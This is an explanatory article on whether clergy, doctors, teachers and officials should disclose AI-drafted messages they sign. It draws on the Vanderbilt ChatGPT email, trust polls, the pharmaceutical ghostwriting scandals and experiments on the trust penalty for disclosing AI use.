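# Disclosure of AI authorship by clergy, doctors, teachers and officials

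## What does a reader trust when a professional signs the words?

Disclosure here means that whoever signs a text tells its recipients, before or as they receive it, that artificial intelligence (AI) helped produce it. Disclosure matters most when people take the words as personal, such as a sermon, a doctor's reply about a test result, a teacher's comment on an essay, or a mayor's letter after a flood. Chatbots such as ChatGPT can draft all of these in seconds, and clergy, doctors, teachers and public officials now often use them to do so. Busy people were signing words that others wrote long before chatbots existed, and professions argued over that practice too.

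In one early case, students were furious even though the senders had disclosed their use of AI. In February 2023 a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University. On 16 February the equity office at Peabody College, Vanderbilt University's education school, emailed its own community about the shooting. HuffPost reported that small print at the bottom described the message as a "paraphrase from OpenAI's Chat GPT AI language model". One student, whose sister attended Michigan State, saw "a sick and twisted irony" in having a computer write a message about community "because you can't be bothered to reflect on it yourself". The next day the associate dean, Nicole Joseph, apologised. According to The Vanderbilt Hustler's *Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT* (2023), she stood by the message of inclusivity but called the use of ChatGPT "poor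 judgment".

The apology is slightly odd, because the senders believed what the email said and had told readers they had used AI. According to an essay from the Prindle Institute (2023), an ethics centre, it is not clear what exactly was worth apologising for. The answer depends on what people rely on when they read a signed message.

### What a signature vouches for

To trust someone is to accept being vulnerable to them when you cannot check their work. A patient who stops taking a tablet because of a message from her doctor is trusting the doctor in this sense. She cannot check the advice herself, and it could harm her if it is wrong.

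A reader can see from the signature whose word she is relying on, and she relies on it for several things. By signing, a professional can vouch that the content is correct, that they gave the matter attention and judgement, that the feeling expressed is sincere, and that they will answer for mistakes. Readers rarely separate these assurances because they used to come together. For example, someone who had written three apt paragraphs had usually thought about them.

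A chatbot can state a falsehood fluently, but a doctor who reads its draft closely can vouch for it as fully as if she had written it herself. By 2024 several American health systems were using a tool in MyChart, an online patient portal, that drafts replies to patients' questions. In a New York Times article that Pinder (2024) quotes, some experts worried that doctors might not be vigilant enough to catch dangerous errors in those drafts. The worry seems reasonable, since a reply that already reads well gives a tired doctor little reason to pause over it.

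Attention is harder to recover. The finished text looks the same whether the signer spent an hour on it or ten seconds, so it no longer serves as evidence of thought. Checking the facts at the end doesn't fully make up for this, because part of the value of composing a message lies in what the writer notices along the way. The Peabody email did not mention any Vanderbilt organisation that students could contact for support, according to The Week's *Vanderbilt University apologizes for using ChatGPT to pen 'disgusting' email*, which cites the Washington Post. Someone picturing a frightened student would probably have put that near the top. (Committees of humans leave out such things too, so the omission is suggestive and no more.)

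Using AI need not mean thinking less, though. Prichep (2025), reporting for the American broadcaster NPR, describes a rabbi named Bogard who argues with a chatbot over religious texts and says he understands them better than he would alone. Pope Leo XIV sounds like his opposite. In February 2026, The Express Tribune (2026) reported, he warned priests of the Diocese of Rome against the "temptation" of having AI write their homilies, and compared the brain to a muscle that dies without exercise. I don't think

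 today, so tomorrow I can't: that is roughly the pope's argument, and it applies to a priest who hands the thinking over. Bogard describes someone who keeps hold of it, so the two men may not disagree by much.

Sincerity raises a different problem, because a true statement can still be insincere. Desai (2026), in *Former CEO faces backlash for admitting to using AI*, reported in October 2026 that Marissa Mayer, the former head of Yahoo, had used AI to answer what makes her daughter special. The chatbot's answer could have been entirely accurate and still missed the point, since the question asks what a mother sees in her child. Borrowed words don't prove that the feeling is absent, since plenty of people grieve and can't find the words. But recipients do treat signs of AI as evidence that it is absent. In the experiments that Lee (2026) reviews for Korean readers in *AI로 쓴 사과문, 받는 사람은 왜 진심을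 덜 느낄까*, people found apologies and thank-you notes less sincere when they carried such signs. Associated Press' *‘I had AI write my breakup text’* (2026) describes the guilt that senders feel over using ChatGPT for personal messages.

Professionals remain answerable for what they sign when AI drafts it. A chatbot can't lose a medical licence or stand for re-election, and at Vanderbilt, Joseph had to apologise. But signers can themselves make it unclear who is answerable. HuffPost mentions two administrators as signers of the email, while EdScoop counts a graduate staff member as a third. According to the email's small print, none of the three had written it.

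This partly solves the Prindle puzzle. Joseph stood by the content and took responsibility, but the senders could not claim to have given the message their attention, and readers could see that from the note at the bottom of the email.

### From spelling correction to unread output

"Used AI" covers very different conduct. A teacher may run a spelling checker on a report she wrote. A preacher may ask a chatbot for the historical background to a psalm, or argue with it over a passage, as Bogard does. Some people ask for an outline and write the sentences themselves. Others take a full draft and edit it, lightly or heavily. At the extreme, the signer sends the output without reading it.

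AI assistance means that a person composed the text and used AI to research, correct or polish it. AI authorship means that AI composed all or a substantial part of the wording, whoever signs it. The boundary is blurry because enough rewriting turns an AI draft into a person's text, and nobody can say exactly when that happens. For example, "paraphrase from" ChatGPT in the Vanderbilt note might mean that someone had thoroughly reworked the output or had changed only a few words.

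Undisclosed AI authorship closely resembles the older practice of ghostwriting, in which writing appears under another person's name without credit to the writer. A human ghostwriter has to think about the subject, but when a professional signs and sends AI output without reading it, it is possible that no person has thought about it.

The philosopher Christian Miller of Wake Forest University draws the line at substance rather than wording. Fuller (2026), who interviewed him, summarises his advice in *A Quarter of Pastors Let AI Write Their Sermons*. Miller accepts help with form, such as grammar, much like the help a university writing centre gives, but he thinks the ideas, arguments and examples have to be the speaker's own.

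The two lines can classify the same sermon differently. If a pastor takes her argument and all her illustrations from a chatbot but writes every sentence herself, this is not AI authorship, because she composed the wording, yet she fails Miller's test. If another pastor dictates his own argument and stories and has the software turn them into prose, that is AI authorship, but he may well pass. For sermons, Miller's line is probably closer to what listeners care about. The wording line is more practical because a signer can apply it without deciding where an idea came from. Miller himself thinks people who see what the tool can do tend to cross his line quickly.

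### When unnamed help misleads

Nobody lists every kind of help they had with a text, and nobody wants them to. A workable test is that leaving out help is misleading only if recipients would assume the writer didn't have it and knowing about it would change how far they rely on the text or what it is worth to them.

The first half of the test mostly holds for AI authorship at present. Lee cites an experiment by Zhu and Molnar in which recipients who heard nothing about AI hardly ever suspected it, although 46% of the 647 participants had written a message with AI in the previous two weeks. People who write with AI themselves still don't expect it from others. In 2024, many patients had no idea that AI had helped to write their doctors' replies, and officials at several health systems acknowledged to the Times that they did not disclose it. Readers' assumptions could change as the practice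 becomes familiar, but the test depends on what they actually assume, so a profession can't pass it by announcing that everybody ought to know by now.

Miller's own rule is stricter. He says it's plagiarism if the congregation doesn't know, and he applies this equally to AI sermons, celebrity ghostwriters and the staff writers of large churches. That seems too strong as a general rule, because a congregation also doesn't know which commentaries the preacher read, and nobody has deceived them about it.

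Three ordinary cases show how the test works.

- **A printed greeting card.** Everyone knows that a stranger wrote the verse, so the buyer's signature misleads nobody. It vouches that the buyer thought of the recipient and chose this card. A paragraph in the buyer's own handwriting is another matter, because there the recipient assumes that the words are the buyer's.
- **A press release.** Reporters expect a communications office to have written it, including, usually, the quotation from the chief executive. They care whether it is accurate and who will answer for it. AI authorship need not disturb either, provided that somebody checks. Members of the public who read the quotation in a newspaper may not know the convention, and for them the answer is less clear.
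- **A pastoral letter.** When a minister writes to a congregation after a death, people assume that the minister found the words, and the letter is worth having largely because of that. Unnamed AI authorship misleads them. A spelling checker does not, since nobody would care. A bishop's circular to several hundred parishes falls somewhere between, because many readers will guess that staff had a hand in it.

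A letter to *Dear Urban Diplomat*, Toronto Life's advice column, describes a real failure of the same kind. The writer was too distraught to speak at their father's funeral and asked a cousin to give the eulogy, which seemed a bit impersonal. The cousin later let slip that he had used AI, and the writer was livid. The admission came too late to count as disclosure, because the family had already taken the words to be his.

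One can object that "would care" gives too much weight to prejudice, since perhaps a patient shouldn't mind how an accurate and kind message was written. But a doctor who keeps quiet because he expects her to mind, and thinks that foolish, is deciding the question for her and relying on her not to find out.

The Peabody email shows a limit of this test. It disclosed the use of ChatGPT at the bottom, so it misled no one who read it to the end, but it still gave offence. Disclosure removes the false assumption about who wrote the words but cannot supply the attention that readers wanted.

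### How much people trust the four professions

How much readers trust a signature depends on who signs. The American polling company Gallup regularly asks people to rate the honesty and ethical standards of various occupations. Its latest published poll ran from 1 to 15 December 2025. The table shows the percentage who rated each group "high" or "very high". The older figures come from Gallup's *December Wave*, the full results for 2024. The 2025 figures for doctors and Congress come from Gallup's *Nurses Continue to Lead in Honesty and Ethics Ratings*, and those for clergy and high school teachers come from an article by Earls on the same poll. A dash means Gallup did not ask about that group that year.

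| Occupation (United States) | Earlier rating | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 64% (2008) | 53% | 57% |
| Grade school teachers | 67% (2010) | 61% | – |
| High school teachers | 62% (2011) | – | 50% |
| Clergy | 56% (2008) | 30% | 27% |
| Local officeholders | 20% (2010) | 20% | – |
| State officeholders | 12% (2010) | 14% | – |
| Members of Congress | 12% (2008) | 8% | 7% |

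Trust in clergy has fallen furthest. Their last majority rating came in 2012, and Christian Daily's *American public have less trust in church pastors* traces the start of the decline to the reports of sexual abuse by Catholic priests in early 2002, two decades before ChatGPT. Good Faith Media's *Survey Finds Americans’ Trust in Clergy Is at an All-Time Low* (2026) reports that in 2025, 48% called clergy standards average and 18% called them low or very low, so low trust is not quite the same as distrust. The rating of doctors rose to 77% in the first year of the pandemic and then fell 20 points. Democrats rate high school teachers 40 points higher than Republicans do.

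British figures look higher, mainly because the question is blunter. For its *Veracity Index 2025* (2025), Ipsos asked 1,022 adults in November 2025 whether they generally trust each group to tell the truth. Doctors scored 85% and teachers 82%. Clergy scored 55%, down from 85% in 1983. Among officials, civil servants scored 52%, about double their 1983 figure, local councillors 30%, government ministers 14% and politicians generally 9%. Ipsos (2025) warns that small changes across 2020 mean little because it switched from face-to-face to telephone interviews that year. The switch can't explain the clergy's 30-point fall, which is too large and mostly came earlier.

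In September 2026, Ipsos (2026) published average trust ratings across 31 countries that included AI chatbots for the first time. Doctors were at 58%, teachers at 53%, chatbots at 23% and politicians at 13%. On these figures, a doctor who signs a chatbot's paragraph makes it much more credible, while a politician does not. The comparison is loose because people rated groups in general, not particular texts. None of these polls asked about attention or sincerity.

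Americans also seem to trust some professionals much more than the institutions that employ them. In June 2026, 28% expressed a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the medical system and 27% in the public schools (Gallup, 2026). Those figures are about half the honesty ratings that doctors and high school teachers received six months earlier. The questions differ, so the exact gap means little, but it is wide enough to suggest that readers would trust a named doctor's signature more than a hospital letterhead. The clergy have no such advantage, since 33% expressed that level of confidence in organised religion and 27% rated the clergy's honesty highly.

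## What did the medical ghostwriting scandals show about disclosure rules?

Drug companies have long known that a doctor who discounts an advertisement for a pill will probably trust a review article in a medical journal by a professor she has heard of. From the 1990s, several companies paid specialist firms to write such articles and then found professors to sign them. This combined ghostwriting with guest authorship, which means naming someone as an author who contributed little or nothing. Journals and universities tried to stop it with disclosure rules. Lawsuits later forced the companies to hand over internal documents, so outsiders can check how well the rules worked.

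### Wyeth and DesignWrite

Wyeth, an American company that Pfizer bought in 2009, sold two menopause pills. Premarin contains oestrogens, and Prempro adds a second hormone, a progestin. Wyeth's main contractor for articles about them was DesignWrite, a medical communications firm. More than 14,000 plaintiffs brought claims over breast cancer that developed while they were taking Prempro, and some 1,500 documents emerged from the litigation. In *The Haunting of Medical Journals* (2010), Adriane Fugh-Berman, a Georgetown University researcher, used these documents to reconstruct the arrangement between the two companies. She had been a paid expert witness for the plaintiffs, so she is not neutral, but she quotes the companies' own emails and proposals.

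The Senate Finance Committee's *Ghostwriting in Medical Literature* (2010) reproduces a March 1999 email in which a DesignWrite executive explained the method to Wyeth. DesignWrite would pick a journal, analyse the data and write the manuscript, then "recruit a suitable well-recognized expert to lend his/her name as author". The firm's 1996 proposal had included a timetable, which Fugh-Berman published in *Ghostwriting 101*.

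| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Wyeth supplies the data report | not fixed |
| DesignWrite prepares an outline | 2 weeks |
| Wyeth reviews the outline | 2 weeks |
| DesignWrite writes a first draft | 4–8 weeks |
| Wyeth reviews the draft | 2 weeks |
| DesignWrite writes a second draft | 2–3 weeks |
| The named author reviews the second draft | 2 weeks |
| DesignWrite adds the author's comments | 2 weeks |
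| DesignWrite helps to submit the article | 2 weeks |

Under this plan, the author first sees the article after 12 to 17 weeks of work and two reviews by Wyeth, and then has two weeks to comment.

DesignWrite charged $20,000 for a review article in 1996 and later $25,000. It also charged $25,000 for each of four reports on trials of low-dose Prempro. Wyeth told the Senate staff that it did not allocate payments to individual articles, which seems inconsistent with these prices. Fugh-Berman found no evidence that anyone paid the professors for signing. They got a publication, which counts towards promotion and research grants.

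DesignWrite reported producing over 50 peer-reviewed publications on these drugs between 1997 and 2003, along with more than 50 abstracts and posters. Wyeth counted 44 review articles by outside academics with "publication support" from the firm. In 2002, Wyeth's management asked for at least one positive study a month.

Some of the professors did more than sign. When DesignWrite approached Sandra Leiblum about an article on menopause and sexuality, she seemed puzzled that she would be the author but not the writer. Karen Mittleman, who supervised the firm's writers, told her, "The beauty of this process is that we become your postdocs!" Leiblum found many factual errors in the material and agreed to be an author only after DesignWrite had made the numerous changes she wanted. Another author tried unsuccessfully to have the ghostwriter credited as a co-author. DesignWrite generally accepted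 revisions that did not change the marketing message.

Mittleman agreed under oath that the Leiblum article, published in 2004, did not acknowledge the freelance writer, DesignWrite, or Wyeth's payment and review, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *Start naming names in the pharma ghostwriting scandal* (2009). She added that acknowledgements were up to the authors and the journal. The journal's editors could know about this involvement only if someone disclosed it.

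### What the articles told doctors

In a 1997 proposal, DesignWrite called hormone replacement therapy "a drug in search of a disease". Fugh-Berman lists the claims made in the articles about its risks and benefits. According to a 1998 article, the data did not provide definitive evidence of a link with breast cancer. A 2000 article reported "remarkable consistency" among studies suggesting that oestrogen protects the heart. A 2002 article on Alzheimer's disease advised starting hormones as early as possible after the menopause. Others suggested benefits for Parkinson's disease, eyesight and wrinkles.

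American regulators had not approved the drugs for any of these last uses, and companies may not promote a drug for unapproved uses. But the regulators did not treat journal articles as promotion.

Randomised trials contradicted much of this. In 1998 a trial in women who already had heart disease found that hormones did not prevent further cardiovascular events. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a large trial in healthy women, found that hormone therapy did not prevent cardiovascular disease and raised the risk of breast cancer and stroke, though it did reduce fractures. Later analyses also found a higher risk of dementia, which one of the articles had suggested hormones could prevent.

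Many earlier studies that simply compared women who took hormones with women who didn't had pointed to a benefit for the heart, so an honest reviewer in 2000 could also have been wrong, but would not have started from a conclusion that a company had supplied. In June 2000, people at a planning meeting suggested John Eden, an academic gynaecologist, as author of a paper questioning whether progestins cause breast cancer. According to the assignment form, the writer was to discuss why progestins might not be responsible. The article came out in May 2003, the year after the big trial, and argued that the evidence did not implicate progestins.

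Fugh-Berman thinks ghostwritten articles almost certainly helped spread hormone use among millions of women who had no medical need for it. That is plausible, but nobody has separated the articles' effect from that of sales representatives and sponsored talks.

### Rofecoxib and Study 329

Merck withdrew its painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 2004 because of cardiovascular risks. A 2008 study in JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association, drew on about 250 documents from litigation over the drug. For clinical trials, Merck employees prepared manuscripts, alone or with a publishing company, and then recruited academics, often as first or second author. For review articles, Merck's marketing staff planned the manuscripts and hired firms to write them, and the recruited academic was commonly the only named author.

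Of 24 trial articles, 22 disclosed Merck's financial support, but only 36 of 72 reviews disclosed either Merck's sponsorship or whether the author had received money from the company. The gap makes some sense, because people expect a trial to have a funder, whereas a review looks like one expert's opinion. But for the same reason, readers needed disclosure more in the reviews.

Jeffrey Lisse, the lead author of one Vioxx trial report, told The New York Times that "Merck designed the trial, paid for the trial, ran the trial" and that the company then sent him the paper to edit. Critics faulted the paper for leaving out some heart attacks. The journalist Levin reports in *What's in a name?*, a survey of these scandals, that Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of some 27,000 lawsuits over the drug, without admitting liability.

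The JAMA study may have included too many people. An article in The Rheumatologist, a magazine for a specialty whose members the study had implicated, checked names against the same public database. It confirmed examples of ghostwriting, but one reviewer was on the study's list only because an unrelated grant application had cited him.

Study 329 is the most disputed case. SmithKline Beecham, now GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), compared its antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil, with an older antidepressant and a placebo in 275 adolescents. In 2001 a psychiatric journal published the results under 22 names, with the conclusion that the drug was generally well tolerated and effective. But a 2015 reanalysis in The BMJ found that scores on the depression scale fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, a difference small enough to be chance. It also found increases in harms, including suicidal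 thoughts and behaviour.

Sally Laden, who worked for a medical writing firm, drafted the article. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, she produced every draft and the named authors had limited input. The lead author, Martin Keller, thanked her for a "superb job" and sent "rather minor changes". A footnote in the published article credits her with "editorial assistance".

Keller and eight co-authors denied in 2015 that this was ghostwriting, and Laden said under oath that some of the authors had been extremely involved. They may be right about the involvement, but the paper's conclusion conflicted with the trial's data, and would have done so even if Keller had written every word himself.

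New York's attorney general sued GSK for fraud in 2004. In 2012 the company agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil charges over Paxil and other drugs. The Department of Justice alleged, among other things, that GSK had helped prepare, publish and distribute a misleading journal article about the trial.

The Study 329 article itself has been harder to remove from the literature. By 2025 other papers had cited it 451 times, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). That year the journal attached its first warning, an "expression of concern", shortly after a lawyer sued to force a retraction. In March 2026 a judge dismissed his suit, ruling that a journal article is not a consumer good, as Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reported. The journal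 was then still reviewing the article, about 25 years after publishing it.

### The authorship criteria and "editorial assistance"

Journals already had rules about who counts as an author. The most influential come from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, a working group of leading journals. By 2010 many medical schools had adopted them in roughly this form, and an author had to meet all three conditions:

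1. contribute substantially to the design or execution of the work, or to acquiring or interpreting its data;
2. take part in drafting or revising the text for its intellectual content;
3. approve the final version.

In 2013 the committee added a fourth criterion, requiring authors to accept responsibility for the content. Darren Taichman, its secretary, told Levin that authors who faced awkward questions about part of a paper had too often replied that somebody else was responsible for it.

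The committee wanted to keep guest authors off the author list, but its conditions can also exclude the hired writer. Someone who writes a whole trial report from the company's data summary has usually had no part in the design and no final say, so she doesn't qualify. The professor who comments on the second draft and approves the third has met two conditions, and can argue that his remarks on the results meet the other.

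The writer then belongs in the acknowledgements, where the companies could understate the writer's role. Staff working for Senator Charles Grassley, the senior Republican on the Senate Finance Committee, examined three of the Wyeth articles and found that all three thanked the medical writers for "editorial assistance" or "assistance". Readers did not learn that Wyeth had initiated the articles and paid DesignWrite to develop them. "Editorial assistance" was true, but it suggests minor work such as correcting commas. A disclosure that says only "used AI" is vague in the same way.

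The forms that authors filled in left another gap. The New England Journal of Medicine asked whether the author or the author's institution had received payment for preparing the manuscript, but not whether anyone had paid somebody else to help. Companies paid the writing firm, not the professor, so a professor could truthfully answer no. American Family Physician asked better questions: whether a professional writer had helped, who had paid for that help, and whether any company had directly or indirectly sponsored the article.

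Disclosing who funded an article could still leave its authorship hidden. Wyeth paid $413,140.60 for a meeting on hormones and breast health, its accreditation as training for doctors, and a medical journal supplement sent to 128,000 physicians. The supplement acknowledged an "unrestricted educational grant" from Wyeth but did not mention DesignWrite, which had drafted the articles. A doctor who read that note would have known that Wyeth paid, but would still have believed that the speakers wrote their own papers.

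### What stricter rules changed

Grassley's staff asked ten leading medical schools and eight journals for their ghostwriting policies. Six schools explicitly banned ghostwriting, three banned guest authorship without naming ghostwriting, and the University of Pennsylvania said it treated ghostwriting as plagiarism. These schools were probably stricter than most, since a survey of the top 50 academic medical centres in 2010 found explicit bans at only ten.

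Enforcement was much thinner. The schools relied on an honour system, and seven of the ten had received no allegation of ghostwriting since 2004. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) explained why in its reply: a plagiarist's victim complains, but a ghostwriter has nothing to complain about. The one case it described came up because the ghostwriter had plagiarised someone else, who did complain. Duke expected its staff to keep records of their part in the research, but unless a department checked them, the school had to take their word for it. (Retained drafts can be a stronger remedy when someone has the right to inspect them.)

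All eight journals required authors to disclose conflicts of interest, and three named ghostwriting in their policies. These rules seem to have had little effect. JAMA's editors ran two surveys of authors, one covering articles from 1996 and the other articles from 2008. They defined an "honorary" author, also called a guest author, as someone who had not earned the credit.

| Articles published in | Guest authors | Ghost authors | Both |
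|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 19% | 11% | 2% |
| 2008 | 26% | 8% | 2% |

The later row comes from a conference abstract that the Senate staff used. Levin reports that guest and ghost authorship combined fell from 29% in 1996 to 21% in the later survey, so the rise in guest authors may only reflect preliminary data. Ghost authorship fell only slightly in the staff's figures. The survey found no significant difference between journals that made authors list their contributions and journals that didn't.

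Surveys of this kind probably undercount, because they ask people to report their own rule-breaking. *Ghost Authorship in Industry-Initiated Randomised Trials* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2007) instead compared the protocols of 44 company trials, approved in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg in 1994 and 1995, with the published articles. It found ghost authors in 33 of the trials, or 75%. Its definition was broad, covering anyone who wrote the protocol, ran the statistics or wrote the manuscript and went unmentioned, and many of the ghosts were statisticians. Company trials are also where ghost authors are most likely to be found. Even so, the gap between 11% and 75% is a reason not to rely on surveys to measure compliance.

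### How the cases came to light

Disclosure rules exposed almost none of the ghostwriting. According to *Medical Ghost-Writing*, it usually comes to light through a whistleblower, a court order, or an academic who refuses an invitation to be named as author. Fugh-Berman refused one in 2004, when a firm working for AstraZeneca sent her a finished manuscript of nearly 2,500 words on the blood thinner warfarin. A few months later a journal asked her to review an article, and she recognised it as nearly the same text under another author's name. The editors rejected it. AstraZeneca and the firm said they had sent her another author's manuscript by mistake.

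In 2009, the journal PLoS Medicine and The New York Times persuaded a federal judge to unseal the Wyeth papers. In *Ghostwriting* (2009), the journal's editors told readers that the documents should make them "very concerned and angry". Courts still kept many other files sealed, and *Challenging Medical Ghostwriting in US Courts* names five drugs affected, including the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. Routine checks of a Word file's properties can sometimes reveal who created it, but at least one ghostwriter had instructions to replace the company employees' names there with the authors' names.

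Companies paid large sums, but mostly for illegal marketing or injuries rather than for hiding writers. Besides GSK and Merck, Warner-Lambert paid $430 million over the epilepsy drug Neurontin, and Forest Laboratories paid more than $313 million over the antidepressant Lexapro and two other drugs. The professors mostly kept their reputations and their publications. UCSF imposed no sanctions for plagiarism in its case because the faculty member had not known about the plagiarism. Washington University in St Louis told a professor that leaving out a company-paid writer violated the spirit of its policy. *Legal Remedies for Medical Ghostwriting* proposed holding guest authors liable for fraud, which would have put some of the legal risk on the people whose names made the articles persuasive.

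Institutions sometimes disagreed about whether an article had been ghostwritten. In 2009 a federal appeals court described Eden's article as the work of a technical writing company. The next year the journal's publisher told Eden that it had investigated and did not believe the article was ghostwritten. Eden had already told the Center for Health Journalism that he regretted signing a ghostwritten article.

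### The medical writers' defence

Professional medical writers say that critics confuse them with ghostwriters. They argue that busy researchers often write badly or not at all, and that a trained writer who is named in the acknowledgements can get results published clearly and completely. In *What Should Be Done To Tackle Ghostwriting in the Medical Literature?* (Gøtzsche, Kassirer and colleagues, 2009), writers, a researcher and a journal editor debated remedies, and the writers proposed a checklist for editors to spot undisclosed help. James Beck, a lawyer whose firm defends drug companies, told Levin that the issue is "mostly bogus", since top doctors can't write hundreds of articles from scratch and editorial help doesn't change the underlying data.

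There is some evidence that professional writers improve trial reports. A 2016 study in BMJ Open by Gattrell and colleagues found that 39% of trial reports acknowledging a professional writer completely reported at least half of a set of standard items, against 21% of those that did not. Some of the researchers worked for a medical communications company, and firms that pay for writers may also run their trials more carefully. Still, it would be surprising if professional writers made no difference to completeness.

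But completeness doesn't guarantee a fair conclusion, and Beck's point about data is weaker than it looks. In 2003 a DesignWrite email explained that Wyeth's marketing team did not want metabolic data in the main paper on a new hormone combination, because including them would make the paper "unusable for promotional purposes". In such a case the data are unchanged, but readers don't see them.

Acknowledging the writers also doesn't fix a slanted article. Jay Siwek, a former editor of American Family Physician, thinks companies realised they could get the same effect by being open about the writers. He argues that such notes tend to make doctors trust the rest of the article more, because it looks honest. Levin quotes this as Siwek's opinion, not a measured result, but Fugh-Berman sees the same shift, with companies now avoiding ghostwriting an article entirely while making sure it contains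 their messages. The writers' defence therefore holds when they work under researchers who control the data and conclusions, but fails when the company controls both, regardless of whom the article acknowledges.

### The same journals on AI

In 2023 the editors' committee extended its rules to chatbots. Journals should not accept a chatbot as an author, because it cannot be responsible for the accuracy and integrity of the work. This follows fairly directly from the condition the committee had added ten years earlier. When they submit, authors must tell the journal whether and how they used AI, and they should report AI writing help in the acknowledgements. "Editorial assistance" was reported in the same place, and both rules rely on authors to be honest.

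Authors rarely comply with rules on disclosing AI use. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing*, examined 5,114 journals and found that 70% had AI policies, mostly requiring disclosure. Signs of AI writing grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without. He and Bu also searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, roughly one in a thousand, disclosed AI use.

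That figure somewhat overstates noncompliance. Many authors will not have used AI, others may have used it only for grammar, which some journals exempt, and disclosures made in cover letters are not published. A publisher's own records give a better estimate of compliance. The American Association for Cancer Research requires authors to disclose AI use on submission. In 2025 it reported that a detector had flagged probable AI text in 23% of the abstracts submitted in 2024, and that fewer than a quarter of authors had disclosed using AI. Detectors make mistakes, but they would have to be very inaccurate to explain a gap that large.

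### Where the comparison with AI fails

DesignWrite worked for Wyeth, which wanted to sell hormones, and readers needed to know about the ghostwriter chiefly because of that connection. A chatbot that drafts a doctor's reply about a blood test usually has no such client. Telling the patient about it reveals no hidden interest, so the strongest argument for disclosure in the Wyeth case mostly doesn't apply. A weaker but real complaint remains, which is that the signer did not do the thinking. In that respect, a politician's speechwriter or a preacher's borrowed sermon is often a closer parallel. The exception is a tool whose owner has something to sell. If a drug company supplied the software that drafts replies to patients about its own drug, patients would need to know for the same reason Wyeth's readers did.

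The human ghostwriters also knew what they were doing. Linda Logdberg, who ghostwrote for about a dozen years, refused to make an attention deficit disorder drug look better than it was, quit, and talked to The New York Times. Several others went public, and the emails between DesignWrite and Wyeth survived because the two companies had to write to each other. A doctor or minister who pastes a chatbot's draft into a letter needs no one else's help, so there may be nobody to refuse the work or report it.

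## Does disclosing AI use preserve trust?

A person who signs a chatbot's draft decides alone whether to tell the reader, since nobody else need know. Most experiments find that disclosure lowers trust, even though people generally trust those who are open with them. When researchers show people the same piece of work with and without a disclosure of AI use, people usually have less trust in the person who disclosed it. This disclosure penalty varies a good deal in size, and researchers who looked for it in at least one large workplace couldn't find it.

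### Thirteen experiments

The best-known evidence comes from *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), which reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. The people who disclosed AI use ranged from supervisors and their subordinates to professors, and the tasks ranged from writing and data analysis to art. In every experiment, participants had less trust in people who disclosed using AI.

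Ober (2025) gives three of the results in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that he used AI for grading. Investors' trust in a firm fell by 18% when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by 20%. These appear to be falls in the average rating, not the share of people who stopped trusting.

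The grading experiment compared a professor who disclosed using AI with one who disclosed using a teaching assistant and one who disclosed nothing, according to Glessmer (2025), a university teacher who blogged about the paper. Professors have long handed some grading to assistants, so including the teaching assistant helps separate a dislike of AI from a dislike of delegation.

Schilke and Reimann then tested whether they could remove the penalty. They softened the disclosure by saying that AI was used only for proofreading, or that a person had reviewed the output. They also varied whether participants already knew that AI was involved, and whether disclosure was voluntary or required. Trust fell each time. Calling AI "just a tool" didn't help either, according to EGADE's *I Use AI at Work*, a summary of the research from a Mexican business school. Disclosure still lowered trust among people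 who liked technology, but by slightly less.

There is a lot of evidence for this effect, but all of it comes from the same two researchers, and the participants were judging strangers.

### Why people mark the discloser down

Schilke and Reimann attribute the penalty to a loss of legitimacy, the sense that someone is behaving properly for their role. People expect a professional's work to come from human effort and judgement. Disclosing AI use draws attention to a departure from that expectation, which makes people more careful about relying on the professional. Someone can seem honest and competent and still seem to be doing the job the wrong way.

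*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a 2026 follow-up by Schilke and Reimann, splits legitimacy into typicality (whether people normally do the job this way), commitment (whether the person is putting in effort and taking responsibility) and authenticity (whether the work sincerely reflects the person's own judgement).

They first asked 130 Americans to imagine an acquaintance in human resources who says that she now uses ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. Of these, 54 had no concerns about it. The other 76 wrote down what bothered them, and their answers fit the three headings fairly well: the practice was "not yet seen as expected", she was "taking the easy route", it could seem "insincere". The fit is less impressive than it sounds, because the questions had already supplied the headings. One of them, for example, defined moral appropriateness as doing the right thing and being sincere,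 so it isn't surprising that people wrote about sincerity. (ChatGPT also scored the answers, and the researchers checked its work.)

In the experiment that followed, 94 participants imagined working in a warehouse and read the managing director's letter dismissing a colleague. Half saw that ChatGPT had drafted it, and the others saw only a spinning "loading" symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.81 without the disclosure and 2.38 with it, a fall of about 15%. This effect is modest. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw no disclosure would be the more trusting about 63% of the time. A replication found the same pattern.

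Schilke and Reimann think the three concerns come in a fixed order. People first notice that something is unusual, and only then ask whether the person cared or meant it. If that is right, the penalty should shrink as AI use becomes ordinary, because people will have no reason to ask the later questions. But the experiment can't establish the order, as the researchers acknowledge, because they measured the three concerns without varying them separately. If doubts about effort and sincerity arise on their own, readers could get used to AI and still mind it in personal writing such as a letter of condolence.

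### Being found out

Staying silent is also risky, because recipients may learn about undisclosed AI use from someone or something other than the signer, such as a colleague or software that flags AI text. Schilke and Reimann found that this kind of exposure reduces trust more than disclosure does. Schilke told Ober that a third party revealing the AI use is "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned".

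People trust someone most when they never learn that she used AI, less when she tells them, and least when somebody else does. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) suggests that being upfront may ultimately be the better policy. That is good advice for someone who is likely enough to be caught that the expected loss of trust from exposure exceeds the loss from disclosure. These results give no reason to disclose to someone who cares only about her own standing and is sure that nobody will find out.

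### Letters cost more than encyclopedia entries

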